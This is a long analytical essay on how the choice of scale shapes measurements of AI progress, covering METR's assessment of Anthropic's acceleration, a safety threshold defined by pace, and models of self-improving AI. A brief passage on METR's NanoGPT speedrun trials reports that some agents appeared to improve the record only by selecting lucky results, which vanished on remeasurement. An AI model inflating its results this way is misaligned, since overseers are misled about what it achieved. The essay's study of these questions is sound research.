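Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a break in four measures. It found one in the ECI, in time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests, but a single straight line best fitted the index based on WeirdML V2, a newer version of the machine-learning benchmark. Lewis treats WeirdML as a control because a single benchmark does not combine old and new tests. The mathematics index does combine them, and its only test from before 2024 discriminates 30 to 40% less sharply than the later ones. Its break looked smaller to Lewis than the ECI's, as his explanation would predict.

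METR's original suite also combines different sets of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of quick, single-step software tasks, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another collection. Progress sped up at about the point where models moved from the quick tasks to the longer ones. Lewis expects the longer tasks to separate models more sharply because each is a chain of steps. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%.

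### Testing the explanation

A benchmark that separates models more sharply doesn't distort the ECI if the fit estimates its slope correctly, because the formula divides by the slope when it converts scores to ability. But regularization can make the difference in slope between old and new benchmarks look too small. If new benchmarks have twice the slope of old ones but the fit gives them only 1.5 times the slope, gains on them will come out a third too large. A steady gain of 8 points a year would then appear to rise to about 11, well short of 15.

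The index's tilt towards reasoning could have a larger effect, though one that is harder to estimate. That effect would be purely an artefact of measurement if reasoning had been improving just as fast before 2024 and the older tests had missed it. If developers instead began improving reasoning faster in 2024, the speed-up was real, and the index is misleading only if people take it to cover every skill.

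WeirdML's results don't show which of these happened. If general ability began improving twice as fast, log-odds should rise twice as fast on any benchmark that measures it, so WeirdML's gentle slope doesn't explain the lack of acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent training didn't focus on what WeirdML tests, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The straight line is therefore consistent with Lewis's explanation, but also with a real speed-up in the skills that developers trained hardest.

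The argument about METR's suite is incomplete, because making tasks discriminate more sharply does not by itself move the point at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon trend would bend if each doubling of human time added less difficulty among the longer tasks than among the short ones. Nguyen and Fithian found such a stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but when they estimated ability directly, their results almost matched METR's horizons. The uneven difficulty therefore seems to have had little effect on the published trend.

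A second possibility is that METR's single curve fits the two sets of tasks badly. Barry's reanalysis gives an idea of how large this error is: treating all the shortest tasks as successes cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 9, or 0.4 of a doubling. At the recent pace, that is about six weeks of progress, too little to turn a seven-month doubling time into one of 3.6 months. The poor fit also can't easily explain why doubling times fell again in 2025, when the best models were already well past the short tasks.

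Comparing developers is a stronger test of whether the ECI's units change size. If they grow or shrink at a certain score, every developer should appear to change pace on reaching that score. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, a difference that Epoch's scores show.

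| Developer and models | Period | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – May 2024 | 126 → 129 | 2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 – April 2025 | 129 → 147 | 20 |
| OpenAI: o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2025 – April 2026 | 147 → 162 | 14 |
| Anthropic: Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | July 2023 – February 2024 | 120 → 127 | 11 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 – September 2025 | 127 → 147 | 13 |
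| Anthropic: Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 – June 2026 | 147 → 162 | 22 |

Anthropic's scores rose from 127 to 147 at about their usual pace, although OpenAI's had sped up sharply in that range. Above 147, Anthropic's progress sped up but OpenAI's didn't. A change in the size of the scale's units at a single score can't explain both patterns.

The comparison is rough, because each pace depends on two scores that could be off by several points. If the ECI favours reasoning, it could also favour the company that trained that skill first, which in 2024 was OpenAI. But even then, OpenAI's models would have had to gain reasoning skill unusually fast. Progress on mathematics, coding and similar work probably did speed up, though the ECI may exaggerate how much.

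A better test would use the same tasks for models from before and after 2024. METR could fit its task-level results with a separate difficulty and slope for each task, then repeat the fit without the short tasks. If the trend still steepened in 2024, the transition between the short and longer task sets could not be the cause. For the ECI, researchers could run older models on the newer benchmarks, balance the mix of skills, and check whether the trend still steepens under different link functions. Many older models would score close to zero on the hardest new tests, so the collection would also need new tests easy enough for them.

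### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR examined the later speed-up at Anthropic from August to October 2026, spending eleven weeks reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the AECI, which includes scores for unreleased models.

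The AECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

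Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the same benchmark results gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 (almost a tripling of the pace). Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This supports Lewis's objection that the assumptions behind a scale determine its intervals.

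The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. When it included models from all developers, METR found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Part of the speed-up could be a single jump. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of larger models, was 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months ahead at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above that trend, which suggests that Anthropic's research overall had not yet become much faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this jump as the whole explanation. Including them raised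 an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay says that a jump combined with a smaller lasting change also fits, having redrawn METR's chart and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the results well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

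Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR publicly listed what it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment on the most disputed point.

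The finding is also limited to tasks with clear answers. Naam's comparison of time horizons with OpenAI's internal records suggests that progress on messier work has been slower, though the comparison covers a different company and only four months.

### A safety threshold defined by pace

These estimates matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the earlier pace, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

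The first condition has no definite meaning without a scale. If the scale is minutes of time horizon, a constant doubling time of seven months means that the pace of progress also doubles every seven months, so AI would have passed the threshold long ago. Progress might never pass it if the scale is accuracy on a test that models have nearly mastered. The AECI gives a more sensible answer than either, but only if a point represents about the same amount of improvement before and after October 2025. If the same improvement earned a third more points after that date, a measured acceleration of 1.9 times would really be 1.4 times.

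Anthropic's own estimates have been very close to the twofold threshold. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Equally good fits range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure.

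METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

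In reply to METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that he agreed with many of its conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. nostalgebraist raises a more specific challenge, asking why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. Both companies roughly doubled their pace once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't yet good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speed-ups, Anthropic could meet the first condition without meeting the second.

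METR's findings partly fit this reply, since METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and most of the evidence on that is redacted. Even on METR's estimate, it is unclear whether the second condition is met. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its share of the increase would bring the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one. Cotra's summary of the policy doesn't specify whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

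Anthropic could make the threshold easier to check by choosing the benchmarks, the fitting method and the baseline period in advance. It would also have to decide what to do when equally good fits fall on both sides of 2. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed if any well-supported fit exceeded 2, while a rule based on the central estimate would let development continue longer under the existing safeguards.

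## What the choice of scale changes in arguments about self-improving AI

Anthropic's threshold reflects a worry that goes back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". A common reply is that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so each round of improvement would achieve less than the last.

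A logarithmic rise on one scale is a much steeper rise on another, so logarithmic returns alone don't settle whether self-improving AI would lead to an explosion. That depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires, and the answer is the same on every scale. Recent estimates differ on whether this condition holds, largely because researchers disagree about how fast AI software is improving.

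### The case for a fizzle

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. One is that "exponential increases in underlying computer capacities lead at best to linear improvements". The main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows at best linearly when computing power grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

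Thorstad invited defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a performance measure that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, introduced a year later, is an obvious candidate. So is Bradley-Terry strength, which rose exponentially in the same chess data. Thorstad would presumably answer that anyone who picks such a measure must also explain why a tenfold rise on it brings a similar rise in the ability to design AI. That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to anyone who uses Elo.

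The logarithmic argument is older than Thorstad's paper. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among earlier critics who expected diminishing returns or other constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes three scenarios, including an "intelligence fizzle" in which an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself, gains log(*w*), and adds that gain to its next effort. If *w* is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the next gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

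The calculation adds log(*w*) to *w*, which assumes that one point of performance supplies one unit of work. When *w* is 1,000, performance is 6.908, so the calculation adds only 6.908 units. If that performance instead allowed the AI to do e^6.908, or 1,000, more units of work, the total would double in every round. The slowdown in growth therefore comes from the assumption that each point supplies one unit of work, and chess ratings provide no evidence for that assumption.

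Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers returns to intelligence, and he didn't endorse the fizzle. The examples he collected showed very different returns. The human brain, for instance, has about four times the cortical volume of a chimpanzee's but brings far more than four times the practical success. He thought researchers should model the causes of progress instead of extending a favourite curve. For example, engineers who think at a constant speed might double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, they would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky treated this as a hint that progress would speed up, not as a forecast.

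### Proportional returns need a ratio scale

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defended the opposite assumption to the fizzle, a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows tenfold in about 24 generations. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

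Percentages have meaning only on a ratio scale. Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a natural-log scale, each 10% improvement adds the same 0.095, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Rescaling can also have the opposite effect. The series that stops at 21% has a ceiling, but all its steps could be about equal on a scale that stretches the region near the ceiling, as counting "nines" does for accuracy.

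Chalmers's solution was to consider only measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence. That probably rules out absurd scales, but Lewis's comparisons of democracies suggest that intuition is unreliable for judging the size of less obvious gaps.

A second version of his argument is more promising. It avoids the word "intelligence" and requires one capacity that improves itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when the first rises far enough. Anyone can stretch the programming scale until the numbers become enormous, so an explosion in programming scores matters only if it also produces something else of value.

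As evidence, Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that the difference in design ability may not have been small. The objection seems right, because the thesis has to hold over many generations.

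Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also wrote that the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". Suppose intelligence is *I* = ln *R*, where *R* is resources. If value grows as e^*I*, it is proportional to *R*. If value grows faster than e^*I*, as Altman claims, each extra dollar buys more value than the last.

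Altman and Thorstad therefore describe much the same curve but draw opposite conclusions from it. Altman's conclusion depends on his claim about economic value, for which his essay gives little evidence. An intelligence explosion also requires research output, which is different from economic value.

### Why the scale drops out

A short model shows which quantities matter. Let *A* be effective compute, and suppose that the actual chips stay the same, so that *A* grows only through better software. Ability θ rises with its logarithm, as Thorstad and Altman say:

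θ = *k* ln *A*

Suppose that research output *R* grows exponentially with ability, at a rate *m*. Then

*R* = e^(*m*θ) = *A*^(*km*)

The logarithm and the exponential have cancelled out, leaving a power of effective compute. The growth rate of *A* depends on research output and on how hard it is to find new ideas:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c*·*A*^(λ*km* − β)

Here *c* is a constant and λ is the return to research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their output less than doubles the pace of discovery. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find as software improves. Growth speeds up if λ*km* is greater than β and slows down if λ*km* is smaller.

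Suppose we instead measure ability as φ = e^θ. Ability then rises as a power of compute, *A*^*k*, rather than logarithmically. Research output is φ^*m*, which is again *A*^(*km*), so the growth equation is the same. A sceptic who uses θ and an optimist who uses φ would therefore predict the same growth, even though they would disagree about whether returns to compute are logarithmic.

The sceptical conclusion does follow if research output is proportional to θ. Output would then grow only with the logarithm of *A*, and any positive β would eventually outweigh it. But this proportionality is an assumption about how much research a more able AI can do, and it needs evidence from actual research work.

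The table compares three values of the exponent λ*km* − β: 0.2, zero and −0.2. With an exponent of 0.2, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. With −0.2, each doubling lowers the rate by about 13%. The first doubling takes six months in every case.

| | Exponent +0.2 | Exponent 0 | Exponent −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
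| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| 20th doubling | 13 days | 6 months | 7 years |
| Total time for 20 doublings | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Twenty doublings are about a millionfold increase. In the first column, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* would become infinite after 3.9 years, although physical limits would stop the growth before then. The explosion would be visible even on a logarithmic scale such as the ECI, because each doubling would add the same number of points in less time. An accuracy scale would hide it, because scores can't exceed 100%.

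In the middle column, *A* grows exponentially and θ grows linearly. A time horizon that is a power of *A* would also grow exponentially. Its gains would get larger over time, but its growth rate would stay constant, so the larger gains would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

Even the figure of 15% depends on the unit, because software progress could be measured by the square root of *A* instead, which would turn the exponent of 0.2 into 0.4. The sign would stay the same, and so would the ratio

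*r* = λ*km*/β

If *r* is above 1, software progress speeds itself up. Most recent research tries to estimate this ratio or something close to it.

### Estimates of the return to software research

The usual way to estimate the ratio λ/β is to use a period when software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew. In the model, steady growth means that the extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, λ/β is 2.

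The remaining factor, *km*, is easiest to estimate by counting copies, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. When software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, and *km* is 1 if those copies do twice as much research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Under its assumptions, AI that could fully automate AI research would therefore cause an intelligence explosion even without more chips. But estimates of software progress vary widely. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that research effort doubles every six months.

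| Measure of software progress | Doubling time | *r* if *km* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time needed to match GPT-2's loss | 8.9 months | 0.7 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 8 months | 0.75 |
| Forethought's compromise | 6 months | 1.0 |
| Compute needed for a given ability in Ho and colleagues' index | 4.6 months | 1.3 |
| Cost of running language models | 3.6 months | 1.7 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the source for the first row, reports that the training time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That figure tracks an old, low level of performance, and progress at the frontier may be faster. The last row is probably too optimistic, because running costs also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits. The choice of measure alone can move *r* from well below 1 to well above it.

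Effective compute also leaves out some of the progress people care about. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations, and it is hard to say how much extra compute that change was equivalent to. Forethought suggests that such capability improvements may have mattered more than efficiency improvements. If they also make AI better at research, counting copies underestimates *km*.

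In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection to counting copies. The method implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates two returns, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. The efficiency return measures how quickly research effort increases the supply of AI labour, and the capability return measures how quickly that effort removes the limit set by tasks only humans can do.

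The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. The pace of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

In this calculation, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths to estimate what share of research tasks AI can do, rather than treating the horizon as a direct measure of intelligence. That share has a clear meaning whatever scale people use for ability. The method assumes that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the long tasks still left to humans. Its weak point is the assumption that tasks like METR's represent AI research, since models seem to do worse on work that a computer cannot score.

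Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI instead. They estimate that one extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to speed itself up. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers gives a current figure of about 9%. In Ho and colleagues' original units, each worth about 24 ECI points, the threshold would be a 29-fold increase in productivity and the current return about eightfold. Changing the units makes both figures much larger, but the return is still below the threshold.

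These results can also be entered into the growth equation. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of effective compute adds about 2.8 ECI points. At 9% a point, λ*km* would be about 0.35, and the 15% threshold implies a β of about 0.56. The exponent is then about −0.2, as in the last column of the growth table. This conversion is rough because Cunningham and colleagues may have assumed a different link between software and the ECI.

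The scale matters again when someone extrapolates. The return might stay at 9% per ECI point as models improve, or a constant return on some other scale might be a better guess, and these two assumptions would give different forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show that this has already happened. A company can speed up once by adopting better tools, even if each later improvement helps less. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly allows that AI could improve itself in important ways without explosive growth.

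### What tenfold effective compute buys

Effective compute is convenient for these models, but a millionfold increase is hard to picture. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that tenfold effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI researcher, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at the job. He describes this exercise as speculative. His median forecast is that effective compute will grow a millionfold, or six tenfold steps, in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

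| | At full automation | After a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50× | 200× |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Quality of each copy | About the 10th best human AI researcher | About 6 standard deviations above the human range |

The last row depends on the choice of scale. Greenblatt also considers measuring quality by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank among professionals 20-fold. Over part of the human range, this roughly agrees with measuring quality in standard deviations. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 2 standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th and someone 3 standard deviations above ranks about 2,700th, an 18-fold improvement.

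Above the human range, steady progress in standard deviations means faster and faster progress in rank. A worker 5 standard deviations above the median would be the best on two Earths, one at 6 the best on 500 Earths, and one at 7 the best on 400,000. Greenblatt thinks measuring by rank is too pessimistic at this level, because the best possible Go program would probably beat the best human from a billion Earths.

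His figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes partly from exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He gives the figure "huge error bars". It also doesn't show how much more research a better AI would do, which the growth equation requires.

By Greenblatt's numbers, three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed supply 3.75 times as much labour, but a developer could instead have used the whole gain to run ten times as many copies. His mix is better only if the improvement of 1.2 standard deviations makes each copy at least 2.7 times as productive. That seems plausible within the human range, since he notes that the best researchers at AI companies achieve far more than typical ones. He acknowledges that there are no human examples 6 standard deviations above that range, and returns could diminish sharply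 there.

### Experiments, training runs and the slowest tasks

In the growth equation, research is a single activity that speeds up as AI improves. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace research compute with more labour. In the baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they were strong complements, so extra researchers achieved little without more compute.

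The disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for full-scale ones. If researchers can test most ideas on small models, better algorithms let them run more tests on the same chips. If they have to test ideas at full scale, the tests need more compute with each new generation of models. Tadepalli's estimates leave out this bottleneck and the compute needed for training, so 49% isn't a complete forecast.

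Training also takes time. In the first column of the growth table, the tenth doubling takes only 1.7 months. A developer whose training runs last three months could keep up only by getting more than one doubling from each run or by shortening the runs. Forethought thinks better algorithms could shorten the runs. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

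Tasks that AI cannot do are another limit. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the processes can be sped up and the rest cannot, so the whole can only become ten times faster. In research, the limit depends on how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli's formula for the most research that unlimited AI labour could support is

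maximum output = *L*·(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

*L* is the output of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, as in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up at σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
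| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

With 90% of tasks automated, the limit could therefore be a modest obstacle or hardly one at all. Researchers would learn more about a possible explosion from better estimates of σ than from another chart of model ability. An explosion also requires α to keep rising, because if the share of automated tasks stays fixed, the limit eventually stops growth from speeding up.

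Even if software research did speed itself up, AI's other abilities might not improve as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that make AI better at improving algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A lab could train models that are very good at reducing the compute needed for training but little better at running a business or planning a biology experiment. Effective compute would then grow rapidly while those broader abilities improved slowly.

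## Which scale best tracks strategically important capability

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on how much research an AI can do rather than on its score on an ability scale, and the same distinction applies to other high-stakes uses. A capability is strategically important if it lets its holder speed up research, win contests, do harm or earn money. No single scale tracks all four. Accuracy is enough when a capability matters only up to a fixed standard, a measure of relative strength suits competition with a rival, and an unbounded scale suits work that becomes more valuable as it gets longer or more plentiful. The best evidence so far comes from tests of what a model can do and how much that costs, although these tests are expensive to build and a strong model can reach the maximum score on its first attempt.

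### How the use decides the scale

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with coding agents. The first has to check the code every few working hours and wants the agent to get more of these short stretches right. As accuracy nears its ceiling, this engineer will notice almost no difference between an ordinary model and one trained with vastly more compute. The second wants to hand over the longest task an agent can complete at a tolerable error rate. This engineer keeps benefiting from larger models because tasks can always get longer.

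The example extends to two developers. Suppose a leader's time horizon doubles every six months and a follower's doubles every year, both starting at one hour. METR's formula with a slope of 0.8 gives their success rates on a four-hour task. If they also compete directly, and strength in the contest rises with the horizon in the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the leader's chance of winning.

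| Years | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on a 4-hour task | Follower's success on a 4-hour task | Leader's chance of beating the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 256 hours | 16 hours | 97% | 75% | 90% |
| 6 | 4,096 hours | 64 hours | 99.6% | 90% | 97% |
| 8 | 65,536 hours | 256 hours | 99.96% | 97% | 99% |

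For a customer who only needs four-hour tasks done, the follower is 25 points behind in reliability after two years and about 3 points behind after eight. For a customer with very long projects, the gap in time horizon grows from 12 hours to more than 30 years of full-time work. In direct competition, the leader wins more and more often.

Some contests reward even the smallest lead. A government might give a whole contract to the highest-scoring model, so the frontier developer would win it every year even as the scores converged. Fogelson and colleagues note that their convergence theorems don't cover such rewards, which depend on several developers' models at once. When luck also affects the result, win rates or Elo ratings better show what a lead is worth.

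The best scale for a single skill can depend on how the skill is used. A chess program on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people. The extra strength could still decide every match against other programs.

Harm can fit any of the three cases. Much of the danger may come once a model can reliably automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through the key steps in making a weapon. The number of targets an attacker can reach has no such cutoff. Getting past active defenders is a contest, and even a good measure of attacking skill doesn't show who would win, because defenders rely on different skills, such as repairing software and detecting intruders.

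Safety scores have a similar problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share ε of cases, and the harm from each case grows by a factor of *r* every year as models become more powerful. After *t* years, the expected harm is

*H* = ε·*r*^*t*

If developers halve ε every year but *r* is 3, expected harm still rises by 50% a year. A benchmark that counts only how often the model misbehaves would show steady improvement.

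### Opposite policies from the same progress

Suppose the four-hour task becomes seriously dangerous once a model succeeds at it 90% of the time. That takes a horizon of about 62 hours, which the leader reaches after three years and the follower after six. A government could supervise the leader closely and use the next three years to prepare, but after that it would have to deal with many developers. If the danger instead comes from very long projects or from beating rivals, the leader keeps its advantage. Regulators could then concentrate on a few companies, but those companies could also decide who gets the most powerful AI and on what terms.

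The same question applies to export controls on advanced chips. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the controls can maintain a lasting gap where unbounded performance matters. Where it doesn't, the controls only delay a rival, provided the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

A three-year delay may still be worth having, because it might be long enough to repair the software flaws that a model could exploit. In the example, the follower takes twice as long as the leader to reach any given horizon, so the delay is longer for harder tasks. If the leader needs five years to reach a threshold, the follower needs ten. Both developers benefit from new algorithms in this calculation, so the follower would take even longer if the leader kept its discoveries secret.

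Whether wide access is good or bad depends on the threat. If one badly behaved model could cause a catastrophe, the least safe developer matters most, and every additional developer adds risk. If many well-behaved models can contain a dangerous one, wide access might provide protection.

Fogelson and colleagues expect concentration in some fields and wide access in others. Their argument doesn't show which outcome to expect in a given field, because that depends on how much people gain from each improvement. Evidence from real tasks can therefore help us choose a scale.

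### What an agent can do for the money

One way to value an agent's work is to ask what a person would achieve with the same budget. METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics compares two curves, *s*ₐ(*x*) for the agent's score after spending *x* and *s*ₕ(*x*) for the person's. It doesn't recommend one metric for every purpose. If more spending hardly changes the score, the score alone is enough. Otherwise, it means little without the budget. For example, the success rate of the programming model AlphaCode rose from almost zero with one attempt per problem to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

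The time horizon makes a comparison with people, but it reduces each attempt to a pass or a fail and doesn't fully specify how much the agent may spend. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon" that uses the whole of both curves. It is the largest budget *x* at which

*s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*)

The agent makes more progress than the person on a smaller budget but less on a larger one. This can happen only if agents make quick gains and then run out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

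Suppose a person needs $2,500 to make a program 1% faster, and an agent finds the same improvement for $500 but then gets stuck. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, because a person with that budget would catch up. Using the agent saves $2,000. Suppose another agent's gains rise with the square root of its spending and also reach 1% at $2,500. It has the same horizon but saves at most $625, by stopping at a 0.5% improvement that costs $625 instead of the $1,250 a person would need. METR thinks the saving reflects economic value somewhat better, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

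METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

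METR then had agents try to improve a record from March 2026, spending more than $10,000. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR measured them again, because the agents had only selected lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. Even for the best models, METR thought only about 70% of the changes would meet the project maintainer's standards.

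At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of human work, which is not far from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. This comparison is loose because experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the total human effort on the project at about $250,000, so the best agents beat people only on a budget of about 1% of that amount.

Running the agent again may not produce much more useful work. METR compares research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only some of the apples, it will quickly pick those, and a second agent with the same reach will find few left. So if one agent does twenty hours' worth of useful work, a hundred agents won't do 2,000 hours' worth. This is a problem for forecasts of self-improvement that count copies of an AI researcher, at least until the copies can also find new kinds of improvement.

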